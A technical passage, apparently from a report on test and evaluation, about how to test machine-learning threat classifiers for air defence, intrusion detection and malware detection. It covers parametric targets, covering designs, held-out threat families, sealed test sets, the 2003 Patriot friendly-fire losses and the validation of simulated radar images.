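Both ideas need adjusting for defence. A car's operator can keep it off the road in snow, but an airport cannot stop someone from attacking in snow. A design domain limits only the conditions in which the developer promises the system will work. An opponent can still attack outside those conditions, and has a reason to do so after learning where they end. Evidence about unknown hazards is weaker too. If cars drive millions of kilometres with few new surprises, the remaining surprises are probably rare, because other road users are not searching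 for the car's weaknesses. An opponent does search, and may attack with a single kind of drone, chosen because it never appeared during ten quiet years of operation.

### Parametric targets

A surrogate target is often a copy of one weapon, with every feature fixed at the best available estimate. If the speed estimate is too low, the test measures the defence against a slower weapon than the real one. A parametric target is a model with adjustable features, such as speed, size, radar echo and the number of pieces that separate in flight. With it, testers can repeat an engagement at many settings to find where the defence begins to fail.

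DOT&E noted in its fiscal year 2024 report that detailed threat models can take several years to develop. In its 2025 report, it recommends parametric threats for ground tests, which connect real equipment to simulated missiles. It also wants the Missile Defense Agency to keep investigating parametric targets so the agency can explore variations in threats quickly and methodically.

Some adjustable features depend on each other. A heavier missile with the same motor flies more slowly, so the model has to link mass and speed or testers will waste runs on weapons that nobody could build. The model also covers only the variations its builders included. If testers can change the number of separating pieces but not their shape, they cannot test how the defence handles an unusual shape. When a weapon is well understood, a faithful copy may still be the better test, since it can include details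 that a general model omits. In either case, testers need separate evidence that the simulated sensor data resemble real data.

### Choosing the runs

Even a short list of factors produces too many combinations to test. The table gives six factors for the airport classifier, with four levels each.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Quadcopter | Large multirotor | Fixed-wing drone | Home-built drone |
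| Motion | Very slow | Slow, straight | Fast, straight | Turning |
| Number | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Background | Clear sky | Cloud | Trees | Buildings |
| Sensors | All working | Dirty lens | Radar off | Camera off |
| Harmless traffic | None | Gulls | Light aircraft | Police drone |

There are 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096, combinations. At 20 minutes per run, testing them all would take about 170 eight-hour days.

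A common shortcut is to take a baseline and change one factor at a time. Wise and colleagues did this in part of their problem set, which has ten test "missions" of 120 images each. Several missions differ from the baseline only in the share of targets, the type of background or the number of confusers (objects that resemble targets, such as a truck or a bulldozer). The hardest mission changes the targets, background and confusers together.

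For the airport example, changing one factor at a time takes 19 runs: the baseline and three changes to each of the six factors. This method makes failures easy to explain but seldom shows how two changes act together. Any two factors have 16 pairs of levels, and the runs include seven of them. Across all 15 pairs of factors, the runs include 105 of the 240 pairs of levels.

A pairwise covering design includes all 240 pairs. Each run contains 15 pairs, one for each choice of two factors, so the design needs at least 240 / 15 = 16 runs, but 16 is not quite enough for six factors. With 16 runs, every pair would have to appear exactly once, so each level of each factor would appear in four runs. Each run would then share its object with three other runs, its motion with three more, and so on through the six factors. These would all have to be different runs, because two runs that shared two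 levels would repeat a pair. Each run would therefore need 18 others, but only 15 exist. Design software can find a set of around 20 runs, which is close to the number needed to change one factor at a time.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three or more factors coincide. The classifier might recognise a fixed-wing drone in front of trees or among gulls, but mislabel it when both are present. The example has 1,280 triples of conditions, and each run contains 20, so 20 runs can cover at most 400, or 31 per cent. Testing every triple takes at least 64 runs, and a known design does it in exactly 64.

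The design can also miss intermittent failures, because a pair may appear in only one run. If the classifier fails a fifth of the time under that pair, the run will miss the problem four times out of five. Nor does the design test values between levels, such as 20 drones at once.

A National Academies chapter on designing operational tests treats defining the space of test conditions, including whether to test at its centre or its edges, as a separate problem from testing a well-defined space efficiently. A covering design helps only with the second. If the team chose four easy backgrounds, the design will combine them thoroughly with the other conditions, but the tests still won't show how the system performs against difficult ones.

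Space-filling designs suit factors that vary continuously. In a Latin hypercube, one common type, testers divide each factor's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and use every slice once. With 20 runs, they try 20 different speeds, instead of the four they would try with the covering design. Space-filling designs work well in a simulator, where changing the speed takes no extra work. They are less useful for categories such as the type of drone, and they do not guarantee that any particular pair of conditions will appear.

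With a sequential design, testers choose each run after seeing the earlier results. If the classifier succeeds at 10 metres per second and fails at 40, the next run can be at 25. Halving the gap five times locates the change to within one metre per second, provided there is only one change and the results are repeatable. Deciding where to test is difficult when there are many factors. *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance* (Stephens, Ross and colleagues, 2024) compares informed and uninformed sampling on synthetic radar images whose direction of view and depression angle differ between training and test. It reports that informed sampling can efficiently measure the effect of this difference as it narrows.

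A Southwest Research Institute team scored each test variable, combined these into scores for whole scenarios, and compared random selection with a method that balanced the scores against coverage. Random selection kept coverage high but made little use of the scores. The balanced method depends on sensible scores, and people may give low scores to situations they have not thought much about.

A reasonable plan for the airport would start with the 20 covering runs and use any remaining time to test conditions similar to those in which the system failed. These later runs cannot give a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, because the team chose conditions where failure was likely. When a simulator can perform thousands of runs, software can take over the search for failures.

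### The Patriot losses of 2003

Tests that contain only threats cannot show how often a system would engage something harmless. The US Defense Science Board (2005) found that, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success. However, the batteries also fired on two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

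The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and the second was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The Register (2004) reported that the British account linked the Tornado's loss to a failure of its identification friend or foe equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, which matches two out of eleven.

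The same two losses were rare relative to all friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500. If each sortie carried that risk independently, a trial with 1,000 ordinary friendly flights would have had a 95 per cent chance of producing no wrong engagements. A test that only added normal traffic would probably have missed the problem. Testers would have needed to include difficult cases, such as an aircraft whose identification equipment does not reply.

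The ratio of friendly aircraft to threats matters as well. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. A classifier that catches every missile and mislabels only one friendly flight in a thousand would still give four false alarms for each real missile. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, and the crews had learned to trust the software. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had faded.

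Patriot's classification was rule-based, so these losses are not evidence about learned components. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats rule-based AI as ordinary software that can be tested with standard methods, but says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Including harmless traffic is probably even more important when testing learned components, because engineers can seldom find such misclassifications by inspection. Much of this testing can safely use real traffic if the sensors and classifier run with the weapons disconnected.

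### The COURAGEOUS test method

A public European method for testing counter-drone systems already includes background activity. The COURAGEOUS project developed it to help police forces and other buyers compare products. The method covers detection, tracking and identification. *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), sets it out as a workshop agreement, a document approved by participants in a standards workshop. CEN states that the agreement is not an official standard.

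The method has ten standard scenarios: a prison, an airport, a nuclear plant, a government building, a stadium, an outdoor concert, a political rally, an international summit, a land border and a maritime border. It allows for different drones, flight paths, weather and clutter. Trackers record the drones' true positions so that testers can compare them with the system's reports. A baseline test comes before the main performance test, and the planned validation of the method included both simulation and trials. INTERPOL's *Project Courageous* says that a wider set of commercial systems should be tested with the method later, and that developers could use the results to improve their designs.

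CEN-CENELEC (2024) explains that the scenarios start from users' needs, so a prison can ask for results that match its own problem. Buyers can also compare two products more easily from tests on the same flights than from sales brochures. The main risk is that developers will tune their products to published scenarios, as researchers have tuned classifiers to MSTAR. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the published setting and changing the drone, path or clutter without telling the developer in advance.

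### When the list of factors is wrong

A well-planned set of runs can still leave out an important factor. The MSTAR images came from two collections, one near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and one at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Wise and colleagues knew this, but they assumed that the collection was not a significant condition and did not separate the images by collection. The background shortcut that Shaya measured makes that assumption look unsafe, though it does not prove that the two sites differed in a way that mattered.

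Repeated runs can reveal a factor missing from the test description. Suppose a classifier succeeds in nine of ten runs on Monday and three of ten on Tuesday, with every listed setting unchanged. A difference at least that large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the team should look for something else that changed, such as the angle of the sun or the software version. Running the tests in random order makes a gradual change in the weather less likely to coincide with a change of drone.

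Hazard analysis can add factors before testing begins. Analysts start with a harmful outcome and work backwards to its possible causes. For example, a battery might shoot down a friendly aircraft if the aircraft's identification reply fails, its track resembles a missile's, and nobody with better information can stop the launch. This leads to tests of failed identification equipment and broken data links, which a team thinking only about enemy weapons could easily omit.

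A red team, a group that plays the opponent, looks for changes that would be easy for an attacker to make and hard for the defence to handle. It is most useful when its members understand the system but did not build it, since the builders may share the assumptions that caused its weaknesses. The team's ideas should become new factors or levels in the test plan. A single dramatic failure proves that a weakness exists but does not show how many other conditions it affects.

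Test designers can take factors from accidents, exercises and combat instead of having to imagine them. The COURAGEOUS agreement reviews past incidents before developing its scenarios. But a record of past problems helps only if somebody acts on it. The identification equipment that failed in Iraq had already performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a lasting fix.

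A team can add a factor late without starting again. Suppose the airport team finishes its 20 runs and then adds a seventh factor with four levels. If all 20 runs used the same level of that factor, 12 more will complete the pairwise coverage. The team does four runs at each of the three remaining levels, and within each set of four, every other factor takes each of its levels once. To do this, the team must know which level applied during the original runs, so it should log details such as the site, the weather and the software version even when nobody expects them to matter.

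## Measuring performance on threats held out of training

Testers can imitate an unseen threat by keeping some of their existing recordings out of training. They remove every example of one threat family, a group of threats so alike that data on one member is informative about the rest. They then train the component on the other families and test it on the one they removed. They repeat this for each family, training from scratch each time, and get one score per family. For each run, they also have to reset anything else they tuned on the data, such as the alarm threshold, because a threshold chosen using the removed family would carry information about it.

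### Leaving out one attack family at a time

Intrusion detection suits this method because public datasets sort attacks into families. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of network traffic. Each record, or flow, uses 82 numbers to describe one exchange between computers. Zaro trained two detectors built from decision trees (random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (1D-CNN and FT-Transformer), and set each detector's threshold so that about 1 per cent of harmless flows would trigger an alarm. When the training data included all six attack families, every detector caught at least 99.9 per cent of test attacks. The table gives the percentage of each family caught when Zaro removed that family from training, averaged over five runs.

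| Family held out | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Distributed denial of service | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attack | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Mean of the six | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

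The botnet and web-attack figures are shaky, since each run had only 221 and 32 test flows for them.

Results depend heavily on how threats are grouped into families. A denial-of-service attack overloads a server, and the distributed kind does so from many machines at once. When Zaro removed the distributed attacks, the similar ordinary ones stayed in the training data, and every detector caught all the distributed attacks. A tester who looked only at that result would conclude that the detectors handle new threats perfectly. However, the neural networks missed nearly all the ordinary attacks after training on the distributed ones. Testers should therefore settle the grouping before seeing any scores, and if two families are closely related, they should also try removing both.

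Results from a single run can also be misleading. The random forest caught 81 to 85 per cent of unseen port scans in two runs and 23 to 26 per cent in the other three, although the runs differed only in the random choices made in sampling and training. Results also varied between datasets. On a second set of traffic, from 2018, the random forest caught every held-out password-guessing flow, compared with 57 per cent on the first.

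It would take less work to alter known attacks slightly and treat the results as new ones. Zaro originally planned to do this and added the held-out families only as a check. The alterations at most roughly doubled a typical feature, and detection stayed between 90.9 and 99.7 per cent even under the most damaging ones. The FT-Transformer still caught 94.6 per cent of the altered attacks but only 22.8 per cent of the held-out ones. Stability against small changes is worth knowing, but it was a poor guide to performance on a new family.

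Many researchers report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless flow. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, because most scans scored above typical harmless traffic but below the highest-scoring 1 per cent of it. An operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms therefore needs to know the detection rate at a false-alarm rate they can accept.

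Held-out tests can still show improvements that ordinary tests miss. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) reports a training method that raised AUROC by less than 0.0001 on known attacks and by 0.061 on an attack class left out of training. Given the port scan results, this gain may not mean that the method catches many more attacks at a usable threshold.

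### New vehicles in radar images

Zaro's detectors sort traffic into attacks and harmless flows, so they can classify a new kind of attack correctly, whereas a radar recogniser that must name one of ten vehicles will always misidentify an eleventh. Researchers call a test open-set if it includes types absent from training and lets the recogniser answer "unknown". The tester counts how often the recogniser gives that answer for new types and how often it wrongly does so for types it was trained on.

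Zhou and colleagues include new target categories among the things a radar recogniser should handle. The standard MSTAR test cannot measure this because the same ten vehicle types appear in training and testing. A team could hold out one of the ten, but the recogniser could be relying on the background instead of the vehicle. The team would therefore need to repeat the test with the background removed before concluding that the recogniser had detected a new vehicle.

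Allowing an "unknown" output does not always improve detection. Zaro tried a simple version on the network data, retraining the tree-based detectors to name the attack family and raise an alarm when they had low confidence that a flow was harmless. Average detection of held-out families rose from 40.2 to 52.7 per cent for XGBoost but fell from 76.2 to 67.0 per cent for the random forest.

### What each split imitates

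A family is only one of the things that testers can hold out.

| Held out of training | Novelty it imitates | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| A threat family | A new type of threat | Sites, sensors and harmless traffic |
| Everything after a date | Whatever changes once training ends | Sensors and recording methods, unless they changed too |
| A place | A new site with its own background | Threat types and sensors |
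| A sensor | A replacement or an upgrade | Threat types, and often the sites |
| A data supplier | Different habits of recording and labelling | Threat types, if the suppliers recorded the same ones |

A random split simulates none of these. In ten-fold cross-validation, a common random method, a team randomly divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. Nearly every test example then has related examples in the training data, as in the random split of ATRNet-STAR, so the score gives almost no evidence of performance on a family that nobody has recorded.

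Malware detectors can perform much worse on computers unlike those that produced their training data. Developers often record what a suspicious program does in a sandbox, an isolated computer. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied detectors that catch about 95 per cent of malware in such recordings, with 1 per cent false alarms. The detectors caught about 17 per cent when they were trained on sandbox recordings and tested on recordings from customers' computers. Adding recordings from customers' computers to the training data raised that to 49 per cent.

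Part of the fall occurred because the detectors had learned to treat a very short recording as a sign of malware. This works in a sandbox, where some malware stops early to avoid being observed, but not on an ordinary computer. Another part occurred because the recordings from customers' computers covered only programs that earlier defences had failed to classify. Adjusting the sandbox test to resemble that harder mix lowered detection from 95 to about 60 per cent. A counter-drone team that trains at a test range and sells to airports could have both problems.

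Holding out a supplier guards against a similar shortcut. If one supplier recorded all the drones and another all the birds, a classifier can score well by telling the suppliers' cameras apart. The team cannot run the split in that case, because removing either supplier would leave no drones or no birds to train on. The team should get recordings of both drones and birds from each supplier before it trusts any score.

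### Malware that appears after training

Malware detection has the best record of tests against later threats, because new malware appears constantly and researchers can date it. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) set three rules for such tests in *TESSERACT*. Every training example must be older than every test example. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious programs must come from the same dates, or a detector can succeed by telling old software from new. The share of malware in the test must also match real use, which they estimated at about 10 per cent for Android apps.

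They applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the rest. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware caught). Two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, scored 0.91 and 0.83 under ten-fold cross-validation. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the detectors scored 0.58 and 0.32.

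The rule about the share of malware mattered as much as the dates. When malware made up 90 per cent of both the training and test data, the same two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96, even in the correct time order. A program that labelled every app as malware would score 0.95 on that test, because its precision would be 0.9 and its recall 1.

To summarise a decline, Pendlebury and colleagues average the score *f* over *N* test periods and call the result the area under time:

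AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Over 24 months, a deep-learning detector had an AUT of 0.64 and Drebin had 0.58, which suggested that deep learning aged better. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, tested this on 259,230 apps and four years of later malware. Over 48 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.50 and the deep-learning detector 0.49, so deep learning no longer had an advantage. Drebin's yearly figures were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, so a tester who stopped after one year would have missed most of the decline. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android figures do not give a general rate of ageing.

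The same pattern appears with newer detectors and data covering more years. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million Android apps, with malware from 1,380 families. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and held back the last month of each year as an ordinary test. LightGBM, the best detector on that test, had an F1 of 97 per cent on it, 59 per cent on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47 per cent on apps from 2018 to 2025. The share of malware it missed rose from 1.7 to 64 per cent, but its false-alarm rate fell from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent, so operators who watched only false alarms would have thought it was improving.

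Regular retraining slows the decline but does not stop it. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors initially trained on apps from 2013. Without updates, one detector's F1 score fell from about 92 per cent on apps from 2014 to 36 per cent on those from 2018 onwards. A method that retrains each month, with up to 400 newly labelled apps, fell from 96 to 71 per cent over the same periods. Missile defence could seldom use this method, because nobody obtains hundreds of labelled examples of new missiles every month.

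These four studies are not fully independent, because all of them draw on one archive, AndroZoo, and on antivirus labels, and the last two come largely from the same laboratory. A split by date also mixes together several causes of the decline. *AndroTruth* (2025) isolates one of them by testing on later malware from families already in the training data, and scores still fell well below those from random splits. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps changed even more than malicious ones. To measure performance on families that first appeared after training, a tester should therefore score them separately from later examples of old families.

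### When pretraining includes the held-out family

Many components start from a model that someone else has already trained, or "pretrained", on a large general dataset. Removing a threat family from the team's own data does not remove it from the pretraining data. For example, a team that tests SARATR-X on a held-out vehicle would have to check whether that vehicle appears in the radar images used to pretrain the model.

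Two recent malware detectors illustrate the difficulty. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that receives no training on labelled apps. On apps from 2017 to 2021, its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 per cent, while a conventional detector trained on earlier apps fell from 92 to 62 per cent. *MARD* (2026) reports similar stability for another agent system, with an F1 above 84 per cent throughout. These may be real advances, because a system that reasons about a program's purpose could handle new code better than one that matches features.

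However, a general model in use in 2026 was probably trained on text written after 2021, including security companies' reports on malware from the test years. The conventional detectors had no access to this later information. To check whether this helped the model, testers could use only malware that first appeared after the model's training data ended and compare the results with those for older malware. If the supplier will not give an end date for the training data, the tester cannot call any malware family held out.

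### Predicting the score on the next family

Suppose a team holds out ten families in turn, with thousands of images of each, and gets a mean accuracy of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of 8 points between families. The images pin down each family's score, but the team still has only ten families from which to predict an eleventh. If family scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent prediction interval for one new family is

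mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* is the number of families and *t* is a multiplier that allows for having estimated *s* from so few. For ten families *t* is 2.262, so the interval extends 2.262 × 8 × 1.049, or about 19 points, either side of the mean. It reaches down to about 71 per cent.

Other intervals from the same data look much better. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is about 84 to 96 per cent, but it describes the average over many future families rather than the result for any one of them. If the team pooled 20,000 images and treated them as independent, it would get an interval of 89.6 to 90.4 per cent. More images of the same ten families would narrow that interval further but would not change the 71 per cent figure.

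Zaro's six families show how wide a properly calculated interval can be. For the random forest, the mean is 76 per cent and the standard deviation is 24 points, which gives an interval from about 10 per cent to well past 100. The impossible upper end is a sign that the normal distribution fits badly, as it often does when some families score near 100 and others much lower.

A bound based on ranks avoids that assumption and requires only that the families be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores, including the new one's, is equally likely. The new family is then no more likely than any of the other ten to have the lowest score, so the chance that it does worse than all ten is at most 1 in 11. Lowering that chance to 1 in 20 takes 19 families. The bound covers only one new family; with three, the chance that at least one does worse than all ten rises to 3 in 13, or 23 per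 cent.

The rank bound does not limit how much worse the component could perform on the new family. It is also only approximate for leave-one-out scores, because each score comes from a component trained on nine families, while the deployed component is trained on all ten. The extra family usually helps, but added data can also make a classifier worse at recognising other threats. The bound is exact if the team keeps ten families out of training entirely and tests one finished component on all of them.

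### When the opponent chooses the family

Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption when the next threat family appears for reasons unrelated to the defence, such as when people living near an airport start buying a new model of drone. It is less reasonable when an opponent can compare several options, because the opponent has no reason to pick one at random.

Suppose an opponent has five new drones, each exchangeable with the ten families in the test, and learns which one the defence handles worst. The chance that the defence handles this drone worse than all ten test families is 5 in 15, or a third, compared with 1 in 11 for a drone picked at random. With 20 drones to choose from, the chance is two thirds. If the opponent designs a drone around a known weakness, the test results no longer put any bound on this chance.

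Selection of this kind can happen without a deliberate search. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, the malware on customers' computers was harder to detect than an average sample because it had already got past other defences. Similarly, the drones that reach the last layer of an air defence will mostly be those that the earlier layers handled badly. Testers can allow for some of this by reporting the worst family's score alongside the mean, and by assuming that an opponent may find and repeat that worst result.

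### Sealed test sets

A held-out threat family is useful only as long as developers do not tune the component to it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in advice to Pentagon evaluators, recommends keeping test data away from the people who build the component. An evaluator can send developers unlabelled inputs and score the labels they return, or require them to deliver the component so that the evaluator can test it privately. Private testing is safer because developers who receive unlabelled images of a new missile can still look at them. Once developers have had the test data, the laboratory advises using a completely new set for the next evaluation.

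Scores also reveal information about the held-out threats. If an independent body reports that a classifier failed on a particular family, the developers will sensibly collect more data like it, and the next score will no longer measure performance on unseen threats. A bare pass or fail reveals less, but repeated testing still makes the results less reliable. Suppose an inadequate component has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, and its developers keep submitting slightly different versions, each with an independent chance of passing. After seven attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 52 per cent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives no figures for how fast this happens in practice, so an evaluator should publish the number of attempts with the result.

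Sealed threat families are valuable because families are harder to replace than images. After each round, the independent body could retire one or two, give them to developers as training data with a full account of the failures, and add new ones. This would give developers the details they need to fix the failures without exposing the families still in use.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory also suggests asking developers to predict their score before the sealed test. A team with the ten-family results above would predict a score between 71 and 100 per cent. If it then scored 50 per cent on a sealed family, the most likely explanation would be that the team's own families resembled one another more than they resembled threats outside that set.

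Malware testers can also freeze a detector now and test it on malware that first appears next year, which nobody can have used for tuning or pretraining. Far fewer new threats appear in air defence, but exercises and combat produce recordings of some. An evaluator who keeps a copy of the fielded version can run it on each new recording before the developers retrain, and add one more threat family to the number tested.

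## Using simulated threats as evidence

Testers can use a held-out family in place of an unseen threat only because someone has recorded it. Nobody has recordings of a missile that an opponent is still developing, so testers have to calculate what the sensors would receive. Live tests can't replace these calculations because of cost, safety and secrecy. A few test flights would also probably miss a rare mistake, such as a classifier mislabelling one airliner in 2,000, but a fast simulator can run thousands of cases overnight.

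Good simulated threats are scarce too. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, another chapter of the fiscal year 2025 report, operational tests of recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community.

### From threat model to outcome

To simulate the cruise missile flying towards a port, testers start with a threat model, which describes the missile's shape, materials and flight path. A sensor model then calculates the radar echo or infrared image, including noise and the surroundings. The component processes this data as if it came from a real sensor. Testers can usually run the component's real software, so they do not have to model it. Finally, an outcome model predicts whether an interceptor launched in response to the component's output would hit, and where the debris would go.

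Errors in one stage of the simulation carry into the next. If the threat model has the wrong tail fins, even a perfect sensor model will produce the echo of the wrong missile. It is also hard to know which errors matter to a learned component, because nobody can list in advance the details it relies on.

Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, found that classifiers trained on simulated radar images did better when the simulator modelled the ground, a detail that an engineer simulating a vehicle could easily neglect. They trained the classifiers entirely on simulated images of the ten MSTAR vehicles and tested them on the 3,203 measured images. The classifiers scored 77.9 per cent when the simulator left out radar waves that bounce between a vehicle and the ground before returning to the radar. Adding bounces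 off perfectly flat ground raised the score to 79.4 per cent, and nine kinds of rough ground gave scores from 82.3 to 86.4 per cent.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification checks whether a simulation carries out the calculations its designers intended. Validation checks whether the results are close enough to reality for a particular use. Accreditation is an official judgement that the simulation is good enough for a stated use, and it is independent if someone other than the developers makes it.

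The simulator in the 2026 study, Salsa, shows why the first two need different evidence. It follows rays from the radar to the vehicle and back. One ray per square centimetre of surface was enough, since scores on the measured images hardly changed when the density was raised to one per square millimetre. With one ray per tenth of a square metre, the score fell to 41.6 per cent. Engineers can find most problems of this kind by adding rays until the simulated images stop changing. However, adding rays will not correct a simulation that assumes flat ground. It would calculate correctly from a false assumption and produce the wrong echoes, which the developers would discover only by comparing them with real measurements.

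Testers call such measurements referent data. DOT&E gives the need for them as one reason why missile defence requires realistic intercept flights.

Testers have no measurements of an unseen threat to check a simulation against, but they can still validate part of it. If a sensor model has correctly predicted the echoes of many objects with different shapes, testers have good reason to trust it on a new shape, because the physics is the same. They don't have this reason to trust the threat model, which depends on what intelligence services know or guess about the missile. A simulated test can show at most that the component would recognise the missile if the missile resembled the threat model.

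Accrediting a simulation for one use does not accredit it for another. A radar simulation may be accurate enough to predict when a missile will come into view but too crude to test a classifier that depends on fine details of the echo.

### The test office's findings on missile defence

DOT&E reports that independent accreditation of the Missile Defense Agency's models has sped up but still has significant gaps. Patriot has no accredited model, and nobody has validated the models of intercept debris. DOT&E wants intercept flights against representative targets before the official simulation runs that would use the debris models.

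Debris is a hard case for a classifier. After the first hit, fragments spread across the radar's view while other missiles are still arriving, and the system has to tell the warheads from the fragments. If the simulated fragments are too few or too regular, the classifier will appear better at this than it is.

The largest gap is the lack of a detailed digital model of the entire missile defence system. The agency had been building one, the End-to-End Digital Integrated System-Level Simulation, but removed its funding in fiscal year 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E says that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. Separate models of each radar and interceptor are a poor substitute because they leave out how an error in one affects the next. The agency does connect several systems in its ground tests, but these run in real time, and it has sometimes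 struggled to keep them working as the models have become more complex.

The Patriot model may be accurate even though it lacks accreditation, but no independent body has confirmed that it is. Some official conclusions already depend on simulation. DOT&E says Aegis has demonstrated that it can engage certain hypersonic missiles, citing flight tests and detailed simulation, although the engagement in the March 2025 flight was simulated.

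### SAMPLE and the gap between simulated and measured images

Researchers can use public radar data to measure directly how much simulation can mislead. The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs 1,345 measured images of ten MSTAR vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the dataset's makers used photographs from the original flights to position the doors, hatches and equipment on each computer model correctly. These positions mattered because the radar's wavelength was about 3 centimetres, so even a small hatch could change the echo.

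The simulated images still differed from the measured ones. The simulated ground was level and had no rocks or plants, the vehicles had no dents or dirt, and the software used approximate physics because exact calculations would have taken too long. These differences were large enough that networks trained on simulated images did far worse on measured images than networks trained on other measured images, which were nearly perfect.

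Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* that classifiers trained on the simulated images scored between 11 and 26 per cent on measured images, where guessing would score about 10. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised the scores to between 73 and 92 per cent, probably because it made the classifiers less sensitive to the background and to individual pixels. But the researchers chose the amount of noise by testing different levels on measured images of the same ten vehicles, which nobody could do for an unseen threat.

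The researchers trained 50 classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. On average, these scored 94.4 per cent on the simulated images and 78.9 per cent on the measured ones. The simulated set included images used in training, but this explains little of the gap, because the classifiers averaged 94.1 per cent on noisy simulated images kept out of training. The table shows the four classifiers that they examined most closely.

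| Classifier | Score on simulated images | Score on measured images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98.4% | 69.0% |
| B | 91.0% | 79.9% |
| C | 99.1% | 81.1% |
| D | 93.5% | 87.2% |

A buyer who relied on the simulated scores would have preferred A to D, although A made more than twice as many errors on real images. The researchers picked these four to cover a range of results on measured images, so this sample does not show how often simulated scores give the wrong order.

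Better scores on SAMPLE have not always been repeated in other settings. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) also trained on simulated images alone, and reached almost 95 per cent on measured ones. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) report that this score fell to 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable setting. They also point out that SAMPLE covers only 70 degrees of viewing direction, and that nobody could match a computer model to an enemy's vehicle as closely as was done for SAMPLE.

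Their own experiment was closer to that situation. They took ready-made 3D models from the internet, gave them generic materials, and used them in two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa. Classifiers trained on MOCEM images scored 80.6 per cent on the measured MSTAR images, those trained on Salsa images scored 86.4 per cent, and those trained on both scored 87.9 per cent. The choice of simulator made a difference of almost six percentage points, even though both use the same basic approximations and produce images that are hard to tell from real ones by eye.

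These scores are well below the 99 per cent that classifiers reach after training on measured MSTAR images, but simulation errors may not explain the whole gap. The simulated backgrounds varied at random, so the classifiers could not learn which patch of grass went with which vehicle. Classifiers trained on measured images may get some of their higher accuracy from this shortcut.

When testers evaluate a fielded system, the component has often learned from real data, but the threat is simulated. If the component fails, the cause may be the threat itself or an unrealistic feature of the simulation. Simulating some familiar threats as well is a useful control. If the component recognises a real quadcopter but not a simulated copy of it, its failure on a simulated new drone is weak evidence that it would miss the real version of that drone.

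### Training and testing in the same simulator

When training and test images come from the same simulator, they share its mistakes, and this alone can make the score high. In a 2026 study by Camus and colleagues, the best classifiers scored about 87 per cent on the measured MSTAR images. The researchers then simulated the same 3,203 views and made the images harder to classify, to imitate the difference between simulation and reality. The classifiers still averaged 93.6 per cent on these simulated images. A team with only the simulated test would have expected about half as many errors as the measured images produced.

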